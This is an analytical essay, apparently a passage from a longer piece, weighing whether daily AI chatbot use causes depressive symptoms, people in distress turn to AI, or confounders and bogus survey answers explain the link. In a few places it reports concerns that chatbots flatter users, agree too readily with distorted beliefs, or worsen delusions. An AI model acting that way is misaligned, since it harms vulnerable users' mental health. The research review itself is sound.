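Perlis also told NBC News that AI use probably makes no difference to some people's mood, or improves it, and that others therefore probably get worse, some of them substantially. This reasoning assumes that AI use causes the one-point gap in PHQ-9 scores. If daily use raises scores by one point on average, and some people's scores don't rise, others' must rise by more than one. If AI use harmed only people who seek emotional support from chatbots, and they made up a fifth of daily users, each of their scores would rise by about five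 points, enough to move from mild to moderate symptoms.

Four observations support the argument that frequent AI use worsens mood. The link between AI use and depression appears for personal use but not for work or school, it remains after adjusting for social media use, it extends to anxiety and irritability, and there are plausible ways a chatbot could make someone feel worse.

### Personal use and work use

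If AI harms mood by replacing contact with other people, talking to a chatbot in the evening should do more harm than using one to draft reports at work. The survey's results fit this weakly. The difference between personal and work use also counts slightly against some other explanations. For instance, if people with depression simply overestimated how much they use any technology, we would expect some link between depression and work use too.

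The same contrast would appear if low mood led people to use AI. An employer or teacher often decides whether someone uses AI for work or school, but people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot at home, so mood can influence personal use more. Lee argues that people who are already distressed may turn to AI because it is always available and they can use it without being judged or making much emotional effort. A study described by Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* fits this explanation. Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, compared with almost half of users with severe psychological distress.

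The comparison with work use has another flaw. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for income but not for employment, and people need a job to use AI at work. Employed people tend to have fewer depressive symptoms than unemployed people, so those who reported using AI at work probably had fewer symptoms to begin with. This could hide a harm from using AI at work, or make personal use look worse than work use when it isn't.

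Lee suggests dividing personal use into three kinds: solving practical problems, asking for advice or reassurance, and seeking company. Lee expects companionship and emotional validation to be more strongly linked with depression and loneliness than practical use is. That is probably right, but if another one-time survey found this pattern, it could again mean either that AI use worsens depression or that depressed people use AI more.

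### Social media use, anxiety and irritability

Perlis and colleagues take the adjustment for social media use as a sign that their results "do not simply reflect online behavior". To measure social media use, they asked how often people used each platform and took the highest answer. By their answers, only 19.9% of the sample used any social media daily, which is surprisingly low for people who joined the survey through online panels. If the question missed much of their real use, adjusting for the answers would remove little of social media's influence on the results.

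The results for anxiety and irritability add less evidence than two independent findings would, because people with depression are often anxious and irritable too, and anything linked to one tends to be linked to the others. Before adjustment, daily users scored about 0.16 standard deviations higher than everyone else on depression, 0.15 higher on irritability and roughly 0.1 higher on anxiety. AI use could produce this pattern by causing general distress, but the pattern would also appear if distressed people used AI more, or if daily users were more willing to report symptoms on a screen.

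A more specific pattern would have been more informative. For example, if chatbots do harm by keeping people away from their friends, frequent users should see their friends less, and frequent users who see their friends as often as before should feel no worse. The January paper does not report how much time people spent with others.

### How a chatbot could make someone feel worse

The oldest proposed mechanism is displacement, the idea that time on a device replaces healthier things such as meeting friends or playing sport. David Harley told the Science Media Centre that earlier research had raised this hypothesis about other digital activities and that he thought the January paper hinted at it. He also noticed that people who used AI more did not use social media more. He speculated that AI might instead displace something more essential, such as "reliance on our own consciousness", though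 this idea would be hard to test.

Whether displacement does harm depends on what AI use replaces. A chatbot may replace a phone call to a sister, but it may also replace a web search or an hour of television. The survey measured how often people used AI, not for how long, so it cannot show how much time AI use took from other activities.

Frequent use might also worsen mood by making people dependent on AI. Someone who turns to a chatbot whenever they feel bad may get less practice at coping alone or asking others for help. Perlis and colleagues cite a report by Phang and colleagues on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which suggested that some people with prolonged daily use became dependent and less socially engaged, while shorter interactions were associated with better well-being. If dependence explained the January results, people who used AI several times a day should have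 had the most symptoms, but they scored no higher than those who used it once a day.

Critics also worry that chatbots agree too readily. If a person with depression says their friends are tired of them, a good friend might dispute this, whereas a compliant chatbot might accept it and help write a message cancelling plans. The British mental health charity Mind warns that some AI is designed to agree or reassure, which can become compulsive and harmful for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that AI may trigger or worsen delusions. On depression, Mind warns instead that some people feel very depressed about the amount of AI in the world, particularly if it affects their work or personal life. That could harm people who never use a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users might miss it.

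Columbia Magazine mentions dozens of news reports of "AI psychosis", in which prolonged chatbot use apparently caused or intensified psychiatric symptoms. Such cases are a good reason to monitor chatbots, but they mostly concern delusions, which the PHQ-9 does not measure. They are also weak evidence about the average daily user, because more than a billion people now use AI and some would become ill anyway.

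All three mechanisms are plausible, and they make the harm explanation more credible than it would be without them. But it is just as easy to think of ways a chatbot might help, for instance by calming someone down at three in the morning.

### The comparison with social media

Perlis and colleagues compare the concerns about AI with those about social media, which researchers have studied for much longer. The research on social media also began with surveys, which found that heavier users were somewhat more depressed. Researchers then followed people over time and ran experiments in which some participants gave up social media.

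Most studies that follow people over time concern young people. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 153 such studies and found a correlation of 0.09 between social media use and depression, so social media use would account for less than 1% of the variation in depression. The raw gap between daily AI users and everyone else in the January survey corresponds to a weaker correlation, about 0.05. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study of 1,195 adolescents, compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. A year later, about six more in every hundred heavier users than lighter users had high depressive symptoms.

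In these figures, heavier use often comes before symptoms, but the symptoms may have begun even earlier. Only about a fifth of the effect sizes that Teague and colleagues collected accounted for how the children were doing at the start. In the rest, a child who was already depressed and already spent hours online would count as evidence that social media leads to depression. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, likewise says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis on associations between digital media* that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. The emulated trial of AI use followed adults over time and found no effect on later depressive symptoms.

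Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random to give up social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled 10 trials, and *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles on well-being more generally. A newer review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers 35 studies. The largest experiment so far is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US presidential election, some for six weeks and others for only the first week. David Lazer co-authored both this study and the January survey.

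The last column below converts each result into PHQ-9 points, using the spread of scores in the January survey. The conversion is rough because the experiments used various questionnaires and mostly younger participants.

| Source | Participants | Improvement, in standard deviations | Rough equivalent in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | 1,491 | 0.25 (depression) | 1.7 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 | 0.22 (depression) | 1.5 |
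| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | 0.17 (well-being) | 1.1 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 19,857 | 0.06 (happiness, depression and anxiety) | 0.4 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 15,585 | 0.04 (happiness, depression and anxiety) | 0.3 |

The reviews draw on many of the same small trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People in these trials know whether they have given up social media, and many probably expect to feel better. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, 295 young adults who chose to do a one-week detox reported 24.8% less depression afterwards, a larger improvement than in any row of the table. Some of that improvement may come from expectation, or from people signing up when they felt unusually bad and then recovering anyway.

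Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups take a break, but this meant they measured only the effect of five extra weeks. Participants gave up a single platform and spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, so the small effects may understate what giving up all social media would do. The result for Instagram was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

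Not every review finds a benefit from giving up social media. Perlis and colleagues cite one that found none, but according to PsyPost it measured positive and negative feelings and life satisfaction rather than depression. A 2024 review by Chris Ferguson concluded that the effects of social media in 27 experiments were indistinguishable from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and disagreed. Among other objections, they said Ferguson had not examined the length of the breaks. On balance, giving up social media probably improves mood a little, at least for a few weeks.

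That makes a small harm from AI more believable, since a technology that people use voluntarily and often enjoy can apparently still lower their mood slightly. But some of the suspected causes don't apply to chatbots. May and colleagues suggest that social media may cause depression through unfavourable comparisons with other people and the fear of missing out, and a chatbot doesn't show users other people's lives. Two other suspected causes, displacement and dependence, apply better to chatbots.

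The ages don't match well either. Most of the social media research concerns adolescents and students, while the January survey found its link at ages 25 to 64 and could not detect one at 18 to 24. A partial exception is an exploratory analysis by Allcott and colleagues, which found that the benefit of leaving Facebook was mainly among people over 35.

The social media research also gives a reason to distrust the January figure. Allcott and colleagues compared their experimental results with estimates from standard non-experimental methods applied to the same data, and those estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

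### How many people the harm would affect

If the whole link were causal, the odds ratio of 1.29 would mean that daily use raises the share of daily users with at least moderate symptoms by about 5 percentage points, from 25.9% to about 31%. Daily users made up 10.3% of the sample, so the share of all adults with such symptoms would rise by about half a percentage point, or some 1.4 million Americans.

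The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the confidence interval, and for the 24% of adults who told Pew in February 2026 that they use chatbots daily.

| Odds ratio | Added among daily users | Added among all adults if 10.3% use AI daily | Added among all adults if 24% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 2.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 1.29 | 5.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
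| 1.46 | 7.9 points | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |

The last column assumes that today's daily users would react to AI as those in 2025 did, but nobody knows whether they would. The table leaves out any effect on people who use AI less often. The harm could also be larger than the table shows, because the gap the survey found could understate it.

On the central estimate, AI would have accounted for about 2% of the adults with at least moderate symptoms in the spring of 2025. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. Social media has many more users, but this higher estimate also extends the results of short trials, mostly with college-age people, to the whole world.

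Although AI use has grown quickly, a resulting half-point increase in depression would be almost impossible to see in national figures. Even with about 20,000 people in each of two surveys, the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points from sampling alone. Depression also changes for other reasons, such as unemployment. Allcott and colleagues cite an index of young people's emotional state that worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. A rise in depression after 2022 could therefore be a continuation of the old trend, and even a two-point fall would be consistent with AI having raised depression by half a point.

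## The case that people with symptoms turn to AI

Perlis and colleagues mention reverse causation in part of one sentence, which lists "greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use" as a possibility without explaining why low mood might have this effect. Sunny Tang, a psychiatrist at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research who took no part in the study, told HealthDay that people with symptoms may use AI to seek help, cope with loneliness or find "validation". Nicholas Jacobson, who works on psychiatry and data science at Dartmouth, told NBC News that "we don't know enough about this" and called for more studies of why some groups are more likely to use AI, according to Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine.

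### Why someone in distress might choose a chatbot

People who feel low need advice and company more than people who feel well, and human help is often hard to get. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) cites national figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. Hao Yu, a Harvard health researcher who worked on McBain and Bozick's survey, describes an acute shortage of psychiatrists, especially for children, in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026). He points out that people can use a chatbot at any hour without an appointment.

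In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) asked 73 Belgian psychology students why they had used chatbots for such support. Students could choose several reasons, and 63% chose constant availability, 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person, and 33% valued anonymity. Only 19% used chatbots because they were free or cheaper than professional help.

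Privacy also seems to matter to young Americans. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

The evidence that a lack of care drives people to AI is weaker, because several surveys found more AI use among people who were getting professional care. Ueda's *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Those seeing a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health support as those who had never seen one. McBain and colleagues found a similar pattern among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health. In the preprint *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety*, more anxious US students were more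 likely both to use AI for health purposes and to use professional services.

Ueda also did not find that people on low incomes or without a close friend to confide in used AI more for this purpose. Black participants had about twice the odds of white participants of using it this way, which Ueda thinks may reflect stigma, limited access to care or mistrust of it. A shortage of care can also affect people who already have a therapist, because they may see that therapist for an hour a week and feel worst on a Sunday night. But on the whole, people who ask AI for help seem to be those who look for help in general. That supports the idea that distress leads to AI use more than the idea that AI stands in for care people cannot get.

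### What surveys of purpose found

The January survey could not test whether people with symptoms turn to AI for help, because its "personal use" option covered all use outside work and school. Other researchers have asked people directly whether they use AI for their mental health.

One of these studies comes from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Perlis's hospital. According to the group's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health*, Cindy Liu and colleagues analysed answers from 675 students in the 2024–25 Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of US college students. The students came from two institutions, an art and design school and a large public university, Fordham University reports.

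The study of AI users that Gawel described is *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint by Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues at Tel-Hai University in Israel. They surveyed 584 adults through an online panel in November 2025. All had used a chatbot at least once in the past year, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* ("Every third user turns to AI for psychological help", 2026).

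The table lists these studies alongside Ueda's, the two by McBain and colleagues, and the Rutgers and Harvard survey that led to the Spanish headline about ChatGPT worsening depression.

| Survey | Participants | Use that counted | Share reporting it | Link with distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | 675 US students | Use of AI for mental health | 18% | About twice as likely with moderate or severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality |
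| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 Israeli AI users aged 18 to 70 | Emotional support, coping advice or mental health help, even once | 29% | 47% among those in severe distress |
| Ueda | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 | Mental health concerns, at least one day in a typical week | 35% | Odds 1.71 times as high with moderate to severe symptoms |
| Rutgers and Harvard | 1,500 people aged 18 to 24 | Emotional support, ever | 34% | More symptoms among the most frequent users |
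| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13% | Not measured |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19% | 28% among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health |

The shares are hard to compare because the questions and recruitment methods differ so much. Ueda's figure of 35% a week is far above the 10% of US adults who told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support at all. Her participants were younger than the adult population. Her invitation also described a survey about seeking help for mental health, which probably made people who look for help more willing to join, and 70% of participants had seen a professional at some time. McBain and colleagues drew on panels recruited by random sampling,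 which makes their shares more trustworthy, but they did not measure symptoms. Even the growth from 13% to 19% is uncertain, because they added the word "stressed" to the second survey.

A comparison within one sample is less sensitive to these problems, and all the surveys that measured symptoms found that people in distress used AI for support more. Hadar Shoval and colleagues also examined attachment, meaning how people tend to relate to those close to them. People who worry about rejection were more likely to seek support from AI, largely because they were more distressed. People who avoid closeness were less likely to seek it, even after adjusting for distress. This again suggests that the people who turn to chatbots would also turn to someone else.

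University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* describes the largest study, an analysis of 2023 and 2024 data from nearly 100,000 young adults. Of those who asked AI about health, 47% screened positive for depression, compared with 38% of those who did not. For anxiety, the figures were 52% and 43%. Yusen Zhai, who led the study, says that anxious or depressed people may turn to AI as a first step towards help, but that repeated reassurance might also feed their worry. The health questions could also have been about physical problems, such as a rash or a sore knee, so these results are weaker evidence about emotional support than the sample size suggests.

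A survey of 5,663 adults in six European countries found that users of "chatbot friends" such as Replika had poorer mental well-being in every country. Savolainen, one of the researchers, similarly suggested that people may take up such chatbots in response to emotional or social difficulties, Futurism reports.

### What a stated reason adds

Asking people why they use AI gives some information about whether the distress or the use came first, unlike asking how often they use it. Someone who asked a chatbot for advice *because* they felt sad must have felt sad before that conversation. McBain and colleagues asked about advice sought "when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", so their question assumes that the feeling came first.

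Many people say they use AI when they feel low, so symptoms can lead to AI use in at least one way. If hardly anyone had said this, it would have been difficult to argue that people use AI frequently because they want help with low mood.

This does not yet show that the route explains the January result. One difficulty is that the link between distress and use for mental health is partly built into the question, because people with more troubles have more occasions to ask a chatbot about them. But the January survey measured how often people used AI for any purpose. A depressed student might ask a chatbot about loneliness while a cheerful one asks about football, and both might use it three times a week. Depression would then affect what they ask about but not how often they use AI.

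Frequent use may also come before the emotional conversations, even when people's stated reason suggests the opposite. Fordham University reports that using AI for other things, such as schoolwork or planning a trip, was among the strongest predictors of asking it about mental health. In the Belgian survey, 29% of the students said they used AI for everything, and so for mental health too. These people may have become frequent users for ordinary reasons and brought their worries to AI later. If so, their emotional conversations resulted from frequent use and can't explain how it began.

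All of these surveys are cross-sectional, like the January one. Sadness that led someone to talk to an AI may itself have followed months of heavy AI use. People can also misjudge their own motives, and a question that mentions mental health may lead them to remember a late-night chat as a search for help when they were mostly bored.

People who turn to a chatbot because they are already depressed could still get worse, either because of its advice or because they stop seeing a therapist. Ueda asked AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI for support. Of these users, 28% reported fewer visits and 14% reported more. Among the heaviest users, who discussed their mental health with AI every day or for long periods on several days a week, half reported fewer. The decline was much more common among past clients than current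 ones, so some people may have finished a course of therapy. Of those still in counselling, 26% reported more visits and 16% reported fewer.

In the first survey by McBain and colleagues, 93% of the young people who had sought advice from AI found it somewhat or very helpful. But the researchers point out in their second paper that people may like the advice because chatbots flatter them, so the figure is weak evidence that their mood improved.

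### Who the daily users are

Daily users in the January survey were disproportionately male, highly educated and well-off. Such people usually have fewer depressive symptoms, so distress may seem an unlikely reason for them to have turned to AI.

Help-seeking could explain the link between daily AI use and depressive symptoms even if most daily users had other reasons for using AI. Nearly half of them used it for work, and many others presumably liked the technology or found it useful. The explanation requires only that, among people of the same sex, education and income, those with symptoms are somewhat more likely to use AI daily. The link remained after Perlis and colleagues adjusted for these traits.

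Differences by gender and age are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In the second survey by McBain and colleagues, 25% of female participants had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and after adjustment their odds of doing so were about twice those of males. Hadar Shoval and colleagues also found that women and younger people used AI more for support. If help-seeking explained the January result, we might expect a stronger link between AI use and depression among women and the youngest adults. But Perlis and colleagues found no difference by gender and no significant link at ages 18 to 24.

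This is weak evidence against the explanation. The January survey had few daily users under 25, and Ueda found no gender difference among US adults aged 18 to 49. She also found that heavy use of AI for mental health was more common among people in their forties than among those under 30 (odds ratio 1.94). That would fit the link the January survey found in middle age, but the estimate is based on only 99 heavy users, and its interval runs from 1.11 to 3.38.

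### Whether there is enough emotional use

Another objection is that people rarely discuss their feelings with chatbots. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, in which only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. In a similar analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from spring 2026, about 6% involved personal guidance. Roughly a quarter of those were about health and wellness, and an eighth were about relationships.

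A fairly large share of users can have emotional conversations with AI even if those conversations are a small share of the total. Someone who asks for help with code thirty times in a day and talks about a divorce once has only one emotional conversation out of thirty-one, but still counts as a person who talks to AI about a divorce.

The effect to be explained is also small. In the January survey, 12.5% of people with symptoms used AI daily, against about 9.6% of the others, so help-seeking would have to account for only about 3 extra daily users in every 100 people with symptoms. If both groups had used AI daily at the same rate, there would have been about 530 daily users with symptoms instead of 688. The difference is about 160 people, or 7 to 8 in every 100 daily users. If all daily users had the same number of conversations, and these 160 people devoted a quarter of theirs to their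 troubles, those emotional conversations would make up just under 2% of all daily users' conversations.

That is about the share in the ChatGPT analysis, so a low percentage of emotional conversations doesn't refute the explanation. If the assumed quarter were accurate, few of the emotional conversations could come from everyone else. But the quarter is only an illustration, and someone can become a daily user with far fewer emotional conversations.

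It is less clear whether enough people turn to AI for support *often*. None of the 73 Belgian students did so daily. In the second survey by McBain and colleagues, 5.8% of those who had sought advice did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of all participants. In Ueda's sample, where emotional use was unusually common, 53 of 1,805 people (3%) did so daily. Ueda's odds ratio for heavy use among people with symptoms was 1.58, although it was not statistically significant. If it also held for daily use, about 3.8% of people with symptoms and 2.4% of the others would use AI for support every day. That gap of about 1.4 points is roughly half the difference required for the explanation to hold.

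The rest could come from people who use AI for several purposes. Someone who already asks a chatbot about work or cooking five days a week becomes a daily user by confiding in it on the other two. In the January survey, 8.8% of participants used AI several times a week but not daily, so a small increase would have been enough to make many people daily users. In Ueda's survey, two-thirds of those who used AI for support did so on only one or two days a week, which is about the increase needed. No survey has measured how many people became daily users this way.

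Symptoms might also lead people to use AI for things other than emotional conversation. Tiredness and trouble concentrating are both items on the PHQ-9, and a person who has them may ask AI to write an email they would otherwise have written themselves. *Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, offers some support for this. Students who used AI for writing or programming had slightly more depressive symptoms, and these links were a little stronger than the one for chat or companionship. But the January survey found no significant difference for work or school use, where this effect should be easiest to see. Among the Chinese students, overall frequency of AI use was also not associated with depressive symptoms.

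## The case that neither causes the other

David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that an unmeasured third factor, such as social isolation, could explain the link between frequent AI use and depressive symptoms as plausibly as either one causing the other. He also suspects that better measurement of AI use might reduce the link to zero. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, doubts that the link is real and thinks that even if it is, it is too small to worry about.

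### What the survey did not adjust for

Perlis and colleagues adjusted only for social media use and demographic traits such as age, income and education. They did not adjust for employment, physical illness, living alone, loneliness or earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

Several of these could produce a link between AI use and depression. Someone who develops a chronic illness may ask a chatbot about drugs and test results, while the illness causes tiredness and poor sleep, which both count towards the PHQ-9 score. Someone who lives alone may ask AI for advice because nobody else is at home, and may also be lonely. A person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may use AI to organise their day and be prone to low mood for other reasons. Earlier depression fits less clearly, because if a person turns to AI when their depression returns, the depression is causing the AI use.

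Job loss could distort the result in either direction. It lowers people's mood, and they may use AI to write job applications. But it also ends their use of AI at work, and 48% of daily users used it for work. If unemployed people use AI less on the whole, leaving employment out of the analysis makes the link look smaller than it is.

Daily users in the survey had higher incomes and more education, which usually go with fewer depressive symptoms, but they were also younger, which usually goes with more. These differences largely cancelled out, and adjusting for the measured traits lowered the odds ratio only from about 1.35 to 1.29. The effects of unmeasured traits might also cancel out, so listing more of them doesn't by itself make the link between AI use and depression more doubtful.

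The adjustment for age was also coarse, treating a 26-year-old and a 43-year-old as the same age, although AI use falls with age and symptoms probably do too. Some of the link at ages 25 to 44 could therefore be a leftover effect of age. The youngest group, which spans only seven years, showed no significant link. That fits this explanation, but the group had too few daily users for this to be strong evidence.

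### How strong a shared cause would have to be

In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) propose a way to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to account for a link. It uses risk ratios, where a risk ratio of 2 means that something is twice as common in one group as in another. Suppose a trait multiplies the risk of depressive symptoms by *S* and is *A* times as common among daily AI users as among other people. If AI use has no effect, the largest risk ratio that the trait can produce between the two groups is

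*A* × *S* / (*A* + *S* − 1)

The E-value is the answer when *A* and *S* are equal. Setting the expression equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The January survey reported an odds ratio of 1.29, which has to be converted to a risk ratio to calculate an E-value. For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest taking the square root, which gives a risk ratio of about 1.14 and an E-value of about 1.5. That is a little low here, because 25.9% of the comparison group had symptoms, and at that rate an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.20. The table shows the E-values from both conversions, along with one based on the difference in average scores and one for the age group with the strongest link. The last column applies the same formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest to no difference.

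| Estimate | Risk ratio | E-value | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio 1.29, square-root rule | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Odds ratio 1.29, from the 25.9% with symptoms | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| 1.08 PHQ-9 points, once a day against never | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Odds ratio 1.54 at ages 45 to 64, square-root rule | 1.24 | 1.79 | 1.47 |

An unmeasured trait could explain the whole link if, after the existing adjustments, it were 1.5 to 1.7 times as common among daily AI users and raised the risk of symptoms by the same factor.

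These are low values. In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were only breastfed, and the E-value was 7.2. In another, an odds ratio of 1.47 between early weaning and being overweight at age 20 had an E-value of 1.71. They conclude that "relatively modest" confounding could explain away the second association, and the same is true of the association in the January survey.

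Loneliness easily meets the requirement on the depression side, since studies commonly find depression at least twice as common among lonely people as among others. The survey did not measure whether daily AI users are lonelier, but a difference of the required size would not be unusual in this sample. Graduate degrees were twice as common among daily users as among others, and urban residence was about 1.5 times as common.

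But the E-value assumes the most favourable case for the confounder, in which every daily user has the trait. Loneliness is not that widespread, so it would have to be more strongly linked to AI use or to depression than the E-value suggests. If loneliness tripled the risk of symptoms and a quarter of other people were lonely, 40% of daily users would have to be lonely to produce a risk ratio of 1.20. If it only doubled the risk, half of them would. Loneliness alone seems unlikely to account for the result, especially since Ueda found that people without a close friend to confide in used AI no more for mental health support. Loneliness, illness and earlier diagnoses together could more plausibly explain it, and the formula also covers several confounders at once.

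A low E-value is not evidence that AI use is harmless, because confounding can also hide an effect.

### Do depressed people overstate their technology use?

Ferguson told the Science Media Centre that most of the effects in the January paper are near zero and that people with depression are known to overestimate their technology use, which creates false correlations. He is right that the effects are small. He also suggests they may be false positives, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 1.46. If the link is false, a systematic error such as overestimated use is the more likely reason.

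There is some evidence for that error. *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use* (2021) compared 325 iPhone users' estimates of their use over the past week with their phones' records. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with recorded use, and more with overestimates than with underestimates. The association between depression and inaccuracy was also stronger among people who used their phones less.

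However, people do not generally overestimate their use. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 44 studies of 52,007 people and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the use people reported and the use their devices recorded. In 49 comparisons of average reported and recorded use, the reported average was too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of the record in only three.

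If people misjudge their AI use in ways unrelated to their mood, the errors weaken any real link between AI use and depression and don't create a false one. The raw correlation between daily AI use and depressive symptoms in the January survey is about 0.05. If people's answers about AI were as inaccurate as those that Parry and colleagues examined, and the errors were random, the true correlation would be about 0.13. Better measurement might reduce the link to zero, as Ellis says, but it might also more than double it.

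The phone studies may also be a poor guide to the January survey, because adding up a week's hours on a phone is harder than remembering whether you use AI every day. If AI use and symptoms were unrelated, the survey would have had roughly 160 fewer daily users with symptoms. Exaggeration could account for those 160 only if about a quarter of the people with symptoms who actually used AI several times a week said "every day", while people without symptoms answered accurately. Some exaggeration is plausible, but this much seems unlikely.

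### Careless and bogus answers

Some participants in online panels don't try to answer truthfully. Panels pay a small reward for each survey, which gives people a reason to finish as many as possible. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center test with 11,114 participants in an opt-in survey. When asked whether they had ever visited the International Space Station, 10% said yes, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of four such questions.

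*More than just noise* explains that careless answers can weaken some correlations and inflate others, though researchers used to treat them as noise that a larger sample would overcome. They are a particular problem for questionnaires on which most people score low, because random answers produce a score above the true average. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* recounts a study by Zorowitz, Niv and Bennett in which careless participants appeared more anxious and depressed than others. As the researchers added more quality checks, the correlations between symptoms and performance on mental tasks shrank.

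The same thing could happen with AI use. Two of the seven options for the January survey's AI question are daily use, so someone who answers at random has a 29% chance of picking one of them. Only 10.3% of the sample did. Someone who answers the PHQ-9 at random scores 13.5 on average and has an 88% chance of scoring 10 or more.

Random answers from 5% of participants could produce the whole raw link between AI use and depression. If the two were unrelated among the other 95%, and the overall rates of daily use and of at least moderate symptoms matched the survey's, about 32% of daily users and 26% of everyone else would report such symptoms, as in the survey.

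Random answers would also explain why people who use AI several times a day score no higher on the PHQ-9 than those who use it once a day. Random answers spread evenly over the seven options, so they make up a larger share of the options few people choose. They would be about 14% of the answers in each of the two daily groups but only 1% of the "never" answers. That would put both daily groups about 0.9 points above never-users, close to the survey's 1.08 and 0.86. People who use AI about once a month, an answer almost as rare, should score about 0.8 points above never-users. That pattern would be strange if AI use affected mood, and anyone with the data could check for it.

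Bogus participants also resemble the January survey's daily AI users in some ways. Mercer found that the impossible questions caught men more often than women, people who said they were Hispanic much more often than white people, and college graduates more often than people with some college. Men, Hispanic people and graduates were also overrepresented among the daily users. But men and graduates may well really use AI more, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

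Two results count against the idea that bogus participants created the link between AI use and depression. First, such participants are especially likely to claim to be under 30, so the link should have been strongest among the youngest adults, but the survey found no significant link at ages 18 to 24. This is weak evidence because that group was small. Second, daily AI users were slightly less likely than other participants to report posting on social media every day (4.8% did, compared with 5.0% of the whole sample). Random answers tend to make uncommon answers appear linked, so if they made up 5% of the sample, at least about 7% of daily AI users should have reported posting daily. This would be strong evidence against a large number of random answers if the social media data could be trusted.

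### The missing link with social media

There are good reasons not to trust the January survey's figures on social media use. Only 19.9% of participants reported using any platform daily. *Irritability and Social Media Use in US Adults* (Perlis, Uslu and colleagues, 2025) used data that the same project collected through the same panel company between November 2023 and January 2024. Of the 42,597 people in that sample, 78.2% used at least one platform daily, and about 30% posted daily, six times the share in the January survey.

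National figures agree much better with the earlier survey. A 2021 Pew report, quoted in *Attentional Bias Is Associated with Negative Emotions in Problematic Users*, found that 69% of US adults used Facebook and that seven in ten of those used it daily. That is about 48% of adults, without counting other platforms. Americans did not stop using social media in the year and a half between the two surveys, so something probably went wrong with the question or the coding. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold drop. Perlis and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

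The earlier survey also makes it harder to believe that AI use has a correlation of 0.00 with both social media use and posting. Its daily social media users were 44 years old on average, compared with 53 for the rest, and daily AI users are also younger than other people. This age pattern would tend to make the correlation positive, while gender would tend to make it negative, because women were overrepresented among daily social media users and men among daily AI users. The two influences could cancel out exactly, but a faulty social media measure would more easily explain the zeros.

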